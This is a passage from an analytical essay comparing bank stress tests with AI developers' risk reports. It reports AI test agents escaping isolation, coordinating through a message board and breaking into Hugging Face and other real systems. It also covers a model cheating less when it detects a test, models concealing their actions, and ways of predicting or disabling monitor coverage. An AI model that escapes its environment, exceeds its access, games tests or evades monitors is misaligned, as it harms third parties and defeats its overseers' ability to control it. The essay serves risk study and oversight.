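with both rises in percentage points. A scenario that adds 6 points to unemployment and leaves rates alone produces a loss of $3 billion, and one twice as harsh produces $6 billion. The bank passes both easily. If rates rise by 4 points and unemployment doesn't move, it loses $20 billion and fails. When rates fall in the scenario, as they did in the Fed's, the second term becomes a gain and the bank looks even safer. (A real bank would also earn less interest, which this formula leaves out.)

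If the harsher scenario led the supervisor to require another $3 billion of capital, that money could absorb a loss from any source. But the bank would still be $3 billion short, because the supervisor based the extra amount on unemployment, which hardly affects this bank. Making a scenario more severe protects against a danger it omits only by luck, and the same is true of risks that an AI risk report doesn't cover.

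Making every variable extreme at once doesn't work either. The ABA Banking Journal gives the example of a scenario in which unemployment and interest rates both reach 50% while the dollar and share prices fall by 90%. That would be hard to defend as plausible. It would also hide which changes hurt a bank, since a bank that loses money when rates rise may gain when they fall.

### Exploratory scenarios and several scenarios a year

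Supervisors can instead run more than one scenario. The Fed used to publish a milder "adverse" scenario alongside the severe one, and the 2013 and 2015 versions included a sharp rise in interest rates. The Fed dropped the adverse scenario after the 2018 law.

In February 2023, a month before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed announced an exploratory scenario, which it uses to learn about a risk without setting capital requirements. The scenario assumed higher inflation expectations, but bankregblog (2023), a blog on bank regulation, reported that it applied only to the trading books of the largest banks. Silicon Valley Bank would not have been included. In 2024 the Fed examined a scenario with rising rates, which also did not affect capital requirements. *The American way*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes the 2024 scenario as an attempt to fill the gap that the bank's failure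 had exposed, and says bankers were divided over it.

Keeping exploratory scenarios separate from capital requirements makes it easier to try unusual ones, since no bank has to raise money because of a speculative story. A bank can also do badly in them without any automatic consequence. If the Fed based each bank's requirement on its worst result across several scenarios, adding a scenario could raise the requirement but never lower it, so banks would have good reason to resist new ones.

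Extra scenarios can miss the danger too. The Bank of England's first exploratory exercise, in 2017, examined seven years of weak growth and very low interest rates. Five years later, the danger was rapidly rising rates. Testing every combination is impractical, because even if each of the Fed's 28 variables could only go up or down, there would be about 268 million scenarios.

### Reverse stress tests

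A reverse stress test starts by assuming a bank has failed and works back to the conditions that would cause the failure. Each bank looks for its own failure scenario, so supervisors don't have to guess the right one for every bank.

The largest recent example is in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), by European Central Bank (ECB) Banking Supervision. The ECB told 110 banks to each find a geopolitical scenario that would cut their capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points, without assuming any new government support. The banks described a wide range of scenarios, including an expanded war in Ukraine, a conflict over Taiwan and cyberattacks. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East.

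The size of the shock that would make a bank lose 3 points is informative but ambiguous. If it would take an implausibly deep recession, the bank may be very safe, or its model may barely respond to recessions. The ECB raises both possibilities.

Several banks in the exercise repeated an old omission, with scenarios in which they lost 3 points of capital but faced no meaningful strain on their funding. The ECB found that many banks model the link between capital and funding poorly, though Dexia had shown how much it matters 15 years earlier. Many banks also planned similar rescues. For instance, 40% would sell loans or other assets, which is much harder when many banks are selling at once.

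The ECB's version was also milder than the name suggests. A loss of 3 points is serious, and slightly worse than the median in past European crises, but it would leave most banks far from failure. The ECB chose the topic too, geopolitics, so banks whose greatest weakness lay elsewhere were not asked to look for it. Even in a completely open search, a bank would rely on its own model and could not find a route to failure that the model doesn't contain. The ECB will discuss the results with banks, and weaknesses in a bank's approach could affect its requirements, but the results will not change the extra capital that the ECB advises banks to hold.

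### The cost of naming a default

A supervisor may know about a danger and still feel unable to include it in a published scenario. If the European Banking Authority had assumed a Greek default in 2011, it would have contradicted European governments' promise. Investors might also have concluded that officials were preparing for a default and sold Greek bonds, which would have made one more likely. Six days after the test results came out, euro-area leaders backed a second Greek rescue that included losses for private bondholders. In March 2012, those bondholders gave up 53.5% of the face value of their bonds.

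The European Banking Authority partly addressed the problem by publishing each bank's holdings of government debt in detail, so that others could run the scenario it had avoided. They did so within days, although their results did not oblige any bank to raise capital. Insurance Journal's *Stress Test Puts Banks’ Euro Zone Debt in Spotlight* (2011) reported that a realistic stress on the weaker governments' bonds could add at least €40 billion to the banks' capital needs, compared with the official shortfall of €2.5 billion.

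Reverse stress tests also offer some political cover, because the banks write the scenarios and the ECB publishes only anonymous totals. The ECB could report that banks had imagined a conflict over Taiwan without predicting one itself. But its breakdown of loan losses does not list government default among the nine kinds of triggering event, though some banks may have put one under "other events".

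## How AI developers state their worst cases

In the European Central Bank's reverse stress test, banks wrote their own scenarios, but the supervisor decided how large the loss had to be. AI developers usually choose both the scenarios and how severe they must be. They either argue that they have dealt with the serious threats or measure the most dangerous things a model can do. Outside researchers have also tried to estimate the expected harm.

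### The structure of Anthropic's argument

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is a detailed example of an argued worst case. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model known only as Model 2.

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object, for instance because it was unethical or illegal. Scheming counts even if nobody can observe it and the output looks harmless. Honest mistakes don't count. Risk is then the "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm induced by misaligned computations produced by covered models". Anthropic divides it into three parts:

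total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk comes from misalignment that nobody intended and that does harm through one of eight listed pathways. Uncovered risk also comes from unintended misalignment, but through any other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or another AI put there on purpose, for example by poisoning the training data. In the eight pathways, a model could:

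1. hold back effort across safety research
2. undermine particular pieces of safety research
3. plant backdoors in code for later misaligned models
4. poison the training data of later models
5. copy itself out of the company and operate independently
6. keep running inside the company without authorisation
7. undermine research at other large AI developers
8. undermine decisions in major governments

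Anthropic then splits covered risk by the type of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind the company has reason to think its models have. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, which means it occurs across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, which means it occurs so narrowly that testers could miss it. For each type,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

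Anthropic rates these factors in words and supports most of the ratings with a numbered claim.

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low, combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

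Mowshowitz points out that these equations are accounting identities, which are true by definition and help only if someone can estimate the terms. He also doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low". Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* did give a rough standard for harm by prioritizing sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%.

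Claim 3 follows partly from its definitions. Anthropic expects pervasive misalignment to show up in training or testing, so it is almost bound to conclude that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The argument therefore depends more on Claim 4, about context-dependent misalignment, where Anthropic is less confident. Claim 4 rests largely on experience with earlier models and on the judgement that current models could not complete all the steps a catastrophe would take. Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, since the relevant context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it.

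### If models can hide what they do

Much of this depends on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Without this claim, observing no sabotage would be poor evidence that none had occurred.

The table uses a made-up example to show how far the damage would spread. It multiplies the three factors in order, with harm as a percentage of a full catastrophe.

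| Misalignment | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 1% × 10% = 0.10% | 100% × 1% × 50% = 0.50% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% × 50% × 40% = 0.02% | 1% × 50% × 80% = 0.40% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% × 5% × 10% = 0.05% | 20% × 5% × 50% = 0.50% |
| Total | 0.17% | 1.40% |

If models can hide what they do, staff prevent less of the harm and have more reason to fear misalignment they haven't seen. The total rises about eightfold because five of the factors get worse together. If Anthropic had misjudged only the first 10% and the true share were 50%, the total would rise to 0.57%.

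Anthropic supports Claim 1 with tests in which its models do badly at several skills they would need: reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only on selected occasions. However, a model that was good at hiding its abilities might do badly on these tests on purpose.

Anthropic has relied on some version of this claim since its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which concluded with moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. In February 2026 it judged that the deception abilities of Opus 4.6 did not "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". It used the same words in April about the more capable Mythos Preview, although by then it had seen earlier versions of that model actively conceal what they were doing in rare cases. The conclusion may have been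 right each time, but it needs fresh evidence for each new model.

Claim 1 also supports Claim 5, that staff would probably prevent most of the harm. For harm they could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a model would have to make many attempts, that many of these would happen where monitors could see them, and that the monitors would catch at least one. If they catch each attempt independently with probability q, the chance of catching at least one in n attempts is

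1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Anthropic's monitors check a 25% sample of some coding activity in which a model might take an impactful action. If they flagged every bad action in the sample, they would have a 94% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. But a second stage, which filters out false alarms, sometimes discards most of the real cases. If it kept 40% of them, the chance of catching each attempt would be 10%, and the chance of catching at least one of ten would fall to 65%. For some other internal traffic the sample is only 0.2%, which gives a 2% chance over ten attempts even if the monitors catch every bad action in the sample.

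Even these figures hold only if a model can't tell which actions the monitors will check. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When the company asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't mention these. That is reassuring only if the models answered honestly, which brings the argument back to Claim 1.

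Catching one attempt may not be enough either. Mowshowitz doubts that dangerous misalignment would look clearly different from the kinds Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

Anthropic admits four limitations of its argument:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.
- Their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
- They might realise more often than the company believes that they are in a test.
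- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

The first directly undermines Claim 1. The second weakens any inference from older models to newer ones, and the other two weaken the evidence from testing. The four do not include the possibility that the list of pathways is incomplete.

### Whether eight pathways are enough

Anthropic addresses that possibility in Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which runs about two pages, compared with nine for Claim 1. Anthropic's argument is essentially that staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that the eight pathways cover what they could think of.

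A careful search is some evidence that a list of threats is complete, but how strong that evidence is depends on how good the search was. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious pathway is missing from the list. If staff would find a missing pathway 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 9%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the chance is still 41%. The list itself doesn't show how likely the search was to find a missing pathway.

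The eight pathways in August are the same as those in February, apart from small changes in wording, although the company's models had become considerably more capable. The first search may have been thorough, or the second may have followed it too closely.

Anthropic narrowed the scope of its threat model between February and August. The February version included harm that a model caused inadvertently, through "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but the August version excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. All three parts of the total concern misaligned computations, so a catastrophe caused by such a mistake would not even count as uncovered risk. Mowshowitz thinks this is a serious gap, and cites a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which much of the harm was incidental.

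Claim 7 also matters for the covered risk. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic refers back to this claim when arguing that the company would catch a model that copied itself out or ran without authorisation. He isn't persuaded. If Claim 7 is wrong, those two pathways also need a new argument.

The best defence of Claim 7 is that many safeguards don't depend on the pathway. Anthropic's monitors look for anything that contributes to the eight pathways, but also for deception, deliberate sabotage, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation. Limits on what a model can reach would also hinder plans that nobody has listed. This is a reason to think the risk from unlisted pathways is lower, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, and it offers little protection against harm that looks like ordinary work.

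In Claim 8, on engineered risk, Anthropic argues that inserting a capable backdoor without detection would be hard, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that someone could tamper with a model for a limited purpose and accidentally cause something much worse. He also points out that Anthropic rates this risk "low", not "very low". The total risk is the sum of the three parts, so it can't be lower than the largest one, however small the covered risk is.

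### Measuring the most a model can do

A developer can also state a worst case for a model's abilities by removing its safeguards and testing what it can do. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) is an early example that went further than removing safeguards. The company was preparing to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone could download, train further and strip of its safeguards. OpenAI could not withdraw the model after release, so before releasing it, the company tried to do what a skilled attacker would do.

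OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into computer systems. The fine-tuned versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. They were at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

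By 2026, AI models were routinely tested with at least some safeguards removed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running models without their release cyber safeguards as standard in cybersecurity evaluations. This makes the results more informative about the model but the test more dangerous. Investigations that year uncovered four incidents in which a misconfigured test gave such models access to the open internet and they got into real systems.

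Even thorough testing measures only a lower limit on a model's capability, since other prompts, tools or training might improve its performance. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, ten independent attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success, and 200 give a 98% chance.

Malicious fine-tuning is a reasonable answer to this problem, as long as the developer claims only that real attackers are unlikely to do better. The result is an upper limit for attackers with a certain amount of skill, money and computing power, all of which the developer has to estimate. The limit also goes out of date, because attackers can keep a downloaded model for years and apply methods that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it. The comparison with o3 also assumes that OpenAI rated o3 correctly, but the tests behind that rating could have missed some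 of its abilities too.

A test can also become too easy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If two models solve every task, they get the same score even if one is far more capable.

Anthropic introduced a harder test, CoBench, to judge whether AI could replace its researchers. A model's score is the share of real past problems at the company for which it can find the root cause. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2's lower score is evidence that it could not replace them, but the 85% is a judgement, and better prompts or tools might raise Model 2's score. The company also has an early-warning threshold,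 at which AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this threshold in July.

Measurements of bad behaviour can also be too low because a model may behave better when it seems to be under test. In one experiment, Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to get high scores by any means, including cheating, then gave it coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The model cheated significantly less when the setup looked like a test for cheating, and its reasoning often showed that it was holding back because the test called for it. Making the setup look like a test had little effect on the version before this training. Anthropic knew what to look for because it had deliberately trained this model to cheat, but it would not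 know what to look for in a model that had learned to cheat unnoticed.

### Models that put numbers on harm

To turn a capability score into an estimate of harm, a developer needs a consequence model, like the ones the Federal Reserve uses to estimate loan losses from unemployment. SaferAI, a French non-profit, started with a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Its researchers gave experts information about tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and asked them to estimate probabilities in a model of a cyberattack.

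In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI expanded this into nine models, each for a different kind of attack. The researchers broke each attack into steps and asked how AI with a given benchmark score would affect four quantities. Some estimates came from human experts, who revised their answers after seeing one another's, and others from language models playing the part of experts. The basic calculation is

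expected harm per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, ten groups each make 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups to 12, the attacks per group to 30, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $2.5 million, the total becomes $72 million. No single quantity rises by more than 60%, but the total harm is 3.6 times as large.

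The experts are uncertain about every quantity, so SaferAI's researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range the experts consider plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution of harm, and a user can take its 95th percentile as a stated worst case.

That percentile depends heavily on whether the quantities rise together. Suppose each follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that multiply, and has a 95th percentile twice its median. The 95th percentile of harm is then 4 times its median if the four quantities are independent, and 16 times if they always move together. Some connection is likely, because a tool that makes attacks easier could bring in more attackers and help each of them succeed.

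The main advantage of this approach is that critics can dispute a number and see how much it matters. It also has weaknesses that more simulation can't fix. Nobody has much data on how a benchmark score translates into successful crimes, so the most important step relies on judgement. The language models that stand in for experts may share the same mistakes. And the nine models, however detailed, don't cover the risk from other kinds of attack.

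### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, draws on all of these approaches. Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers also have to look for other risks that could affect society on a large scale.

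For each risk, developers must write an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail, test the model, and use the scenarios to model how harm could occur. They must then estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a number, a score or a description, so both a SaferAI-style distribution and a rating of "low" could qualify. Developers must also explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model.

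The code requires developers to include a safety margin before they accept a risk. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model's capabilities, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The code also lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a factor, so a developer whose past worst cases had often proved too mild would have a reason to widen its margin. But it doesn't say how large a margin should be or how severe a scenario has to be.

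Developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For Anthropic's argument, one obvious condition is evidence that a model has strong covert capabilities.

### The comparison with a bank scenario

The Federal Reserve's scenario is much more specific than any of these.

| | Who sets the severity | What is in numbers | What is left in words |
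|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve stress test | The supervisor, mostly by written rules | 28 variables, losses and capital | The story behind the recession |
| Anthropic's misalignment argument | The developer | Some test results and monitoring rates | Probability, harm and overall risk |
| OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning | The developer, by how hard it tries | Test scores | The harm those scores could lead to |
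| SaferAI's cyber models | The researchers and their experts | Every factor, with a range | The choice of attacks to model |
| The EU code | The developer, within general requirements | No fixed severity or margin | Nearly all the requirements |

The Fed can draw on decades of data on unemployment and house prices, which have standard definitions, and it can measure a bank's losses in dollars. AI developers have no comparable data on sabotage by AI models, so a precise probability from Anthropic might only have made a guess look exact. The company could still have given ranges, which would have shown readers how far apart "low" and "very low" are.

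The Fed applies the same scenario to 32 banks, so anyone can compare their results. AI developers choose their own worst cases, so if two of them report low risk, one may have assumed weaker attackers or listed fewer pathways. A developer that chooses a harsher worst case may have to delay a release or spend more on safeguards, while a rival that chooses a milder one avoids both. Banks also have a reason to choose mild scenarios when they write their own, but they can't choose the one that sets their capital requirement.

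Bank stress tests and AI risk assessments also differ in the consequences of their results. A bank whose capital falls below its requirement faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. Anthropic's argument about the third pathway, backdoors in code, relies partly on a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. The company believes it could build one and would invest in it if necessary. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to specify in advance what would make the safeguard necessary, and to commit to acting when that happens.

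## How AI risk statements held up in 2026

Events can test an AI developer's worst case by disproving a premise of its risk assessment, such as the belief that a test environment is cut off from the internet. They can also cross a threshold at which the developer has promised to act, or exceed the harm ceiling, which is the most harm the assessment allows for. In 2026, several premises proved false and Anthropic crossed one of its thresholds, but no known harm came close to a catastrophe.

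### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computer systems with some safeguards switched off, and relies on isolation to keep the tests harmless. In July 2026, models taking one of these tests got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

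OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand and believed it would hold. Its first public account of the break-in, on 21 July, still described the tests as running in "a highly isolated environment" (OpenAI, 2026). That isolation was an assumption with no number or rating attached, and staff had seen evidence against it since May. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). An agent here is a model that works through a long task on its own.

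| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the service, and staff find that agents had taken control of it |
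| 7 July | Tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model did it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |

OpenAI staff therefore knew more than six weeks before the break-in that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The isolation had failed, and so had the assumption that somebody would stop the test if a model got out.

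OpenAI says organisations should stop assuming that serious cyberattacks need continuous human direction, proceed one step at a time, or are limited by the attention and coordination of individual people. The last assumption matters most when estimating a worst case. If each of 1,000 test runs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. In that case, usually only one or two get out if the runs are separate, but all 1,000 can follow if agents can leave messages for one another, and a tester who measured each agent alone would miss this.

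The test itself made trouble more likely by giving agents more reason and more time to look for a way around the rules. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in. Unsolved tasks and long reasoning both help to measure a model's upper limit.

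The general danger was already known. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The day before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, it described another case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

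### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI's main reply is that the models lacked protections that its customers get. Its products give a model standing instructions and use a second model to review risky actions. When OpenAI repeated the test with its product instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning but had not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

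This is a fair defence of OpenAI's products, since a risk assessment that covered only what customers can do with a protected model would not have failed in July. It is a weaker defence of how the company handles its models internally, where those protections were missing. A developer that removes safeguards to measure a model's worst case has to replace them with something else. OpenAI relied on isolation, which had to withstand the abilities the test was meant to measure.

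The claim about monitoring also deserves caution. OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident, so they ought to do well on it. Staff investigated an alert on 27 June, found the message board and let the test continue, so an earlier alert might not have been enough. The problem also began before the test. OpenAI found that models had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during training, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

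OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that today's models make loss of control possible. It paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and now requires monitoring of written reasoning in tests of its stronger models that use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. This last change directly addresses the decision of 27 June.

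### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic began to search its own test records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

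An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and believed this itself, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed for months. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach, out of three, had not noticed either. A spot check would probably have missed the problem too, since a random sample of 1% of the runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six.

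The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing harmful software would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published the software, and fifteen real systems ran it. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible improvement but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

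Anthropic corrected this account twice. Its first search missed a set of test records, and in August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a fourth intrusion. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious. The fourth intrusion dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February, it therefore didn't know that one of its models had already broken into someone else's systems. This doesn't make the rating wrong, but anyone reassured by the apparent lack of intrusions was relying on a record nobody had checked.

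Anthropic also corrected its account of the cause. On 30 July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then the UK AI Security Institute had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests, in which the model was deliberately given internet access, so closing the connection would not have been a complete solution.

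None of the eight pathways in Anthropic's threat model covers a model breaking into an unrelated company while trying to finish a test, so even these modest incidents are evidence that the list has gaps. Anthropic could answer that it listed routes to catastrophe, and that stealing credentials and a few hundred rows of data is far from catastrophic. That answer is reasonable for these four cases, but less reassuring if the same lapse involves a more capable model or a target such as a hospital.

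Anthropic accepts that it has to model this threat differently. It had treated a test with only fictional targets as low-risk, but now thinks a capable agent can be dangerous even in an environment that holds nothing sensitive. Like OpenAI, it says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

### Filters that were not running

Anthropic also uses filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, when the filters did not cover chats with contractors. The article presents this as the most serious disclosure in the August risk report, although most press coverage led with misalignment.

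A gap in coverage can matter much more than the accuracy of the filters. Suppose the filters stop 99% of the dangerous requests they check. If they check every request, 1% of the dangerous ones get through. If 5% of requests bypass the filters, about 6% of the dangerous ones get through, and even perfect filters would only reduce this to 5%. An estimate of the filters' accuracy would not have accounted for the gap. The real increase in risk was probably smaller than this example implies, because contractors are a limited group and may be less likely than the public to seek a weapon.

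The February report came out during these eleven months, so it assessed a safeguard that was partly off. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after the fact, though no higher than "low". The company changed its view of a past period because a premise had been false at the time.

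The misalignment rating also rose in August, from "very low" to "low", but the new rating covered more capable models and allowed for greater uncertainty. The rise therefore doesn't show that the old rating was wrong for the earlier models.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their examination of the August misalignment argument as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither, and METR made minor edits that did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a developer's report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they have little chance of discovering that a filter is off or that a test is connected to the internet, which were the failures that mattered in 2026.

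### A ceiling on the speed of research

Anthropic's risk reports also cover the danger that AI will take over AI research, which could bring far more capable models before anyone is ready for them. In February, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. The argument drew on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR repeated its verdict in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

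METR still accepted the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence, but other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6. The report's conclusion was probably right even though its argument was bad, much as in the collider case that Ord and colleagues describe.

Anthropic revised its policy in July, including the early-warning threshold for this danger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the new threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in its models at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

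The company's public position then changed quickly:

- 14 August: AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported.
- First week of November: in the papers for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- 5 November: METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it.
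- 10 November: in an amended filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, on the basis of the progress it expected and not of what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic and METR still disagree about what happened over the summer. If the threshold is based on expectations, a company can cross it before the speed-up arrives, as an early warning should allow. But if METR's suspicion is right, the speed-up had arrived by mid-July and the acknowledgement came almost four months late. At METR's main estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, four months would bring as much progress as used to take more than seven.

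### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

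The main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with a ratio well below the threshold of 2 or well above it.

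The answer also depends on choices that the interval leaves out.

| Estimate | Current pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| The same data analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic, on the release of Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
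| Anthropic, in a document on its Haiku model | About 1.7 |

METR says the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than other developers' models. The last two rows come from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Mowshowitz attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to newer internal models. He writes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders therefore can't check this ceiling with public data.

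METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list what it had to leave out. It adds that much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. The redactions may be justified, since publishing the details could add to the risk from fast progress, but they leave readers to judge METR's conclusions largely on trust.

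### Whether AI caused the speed-up

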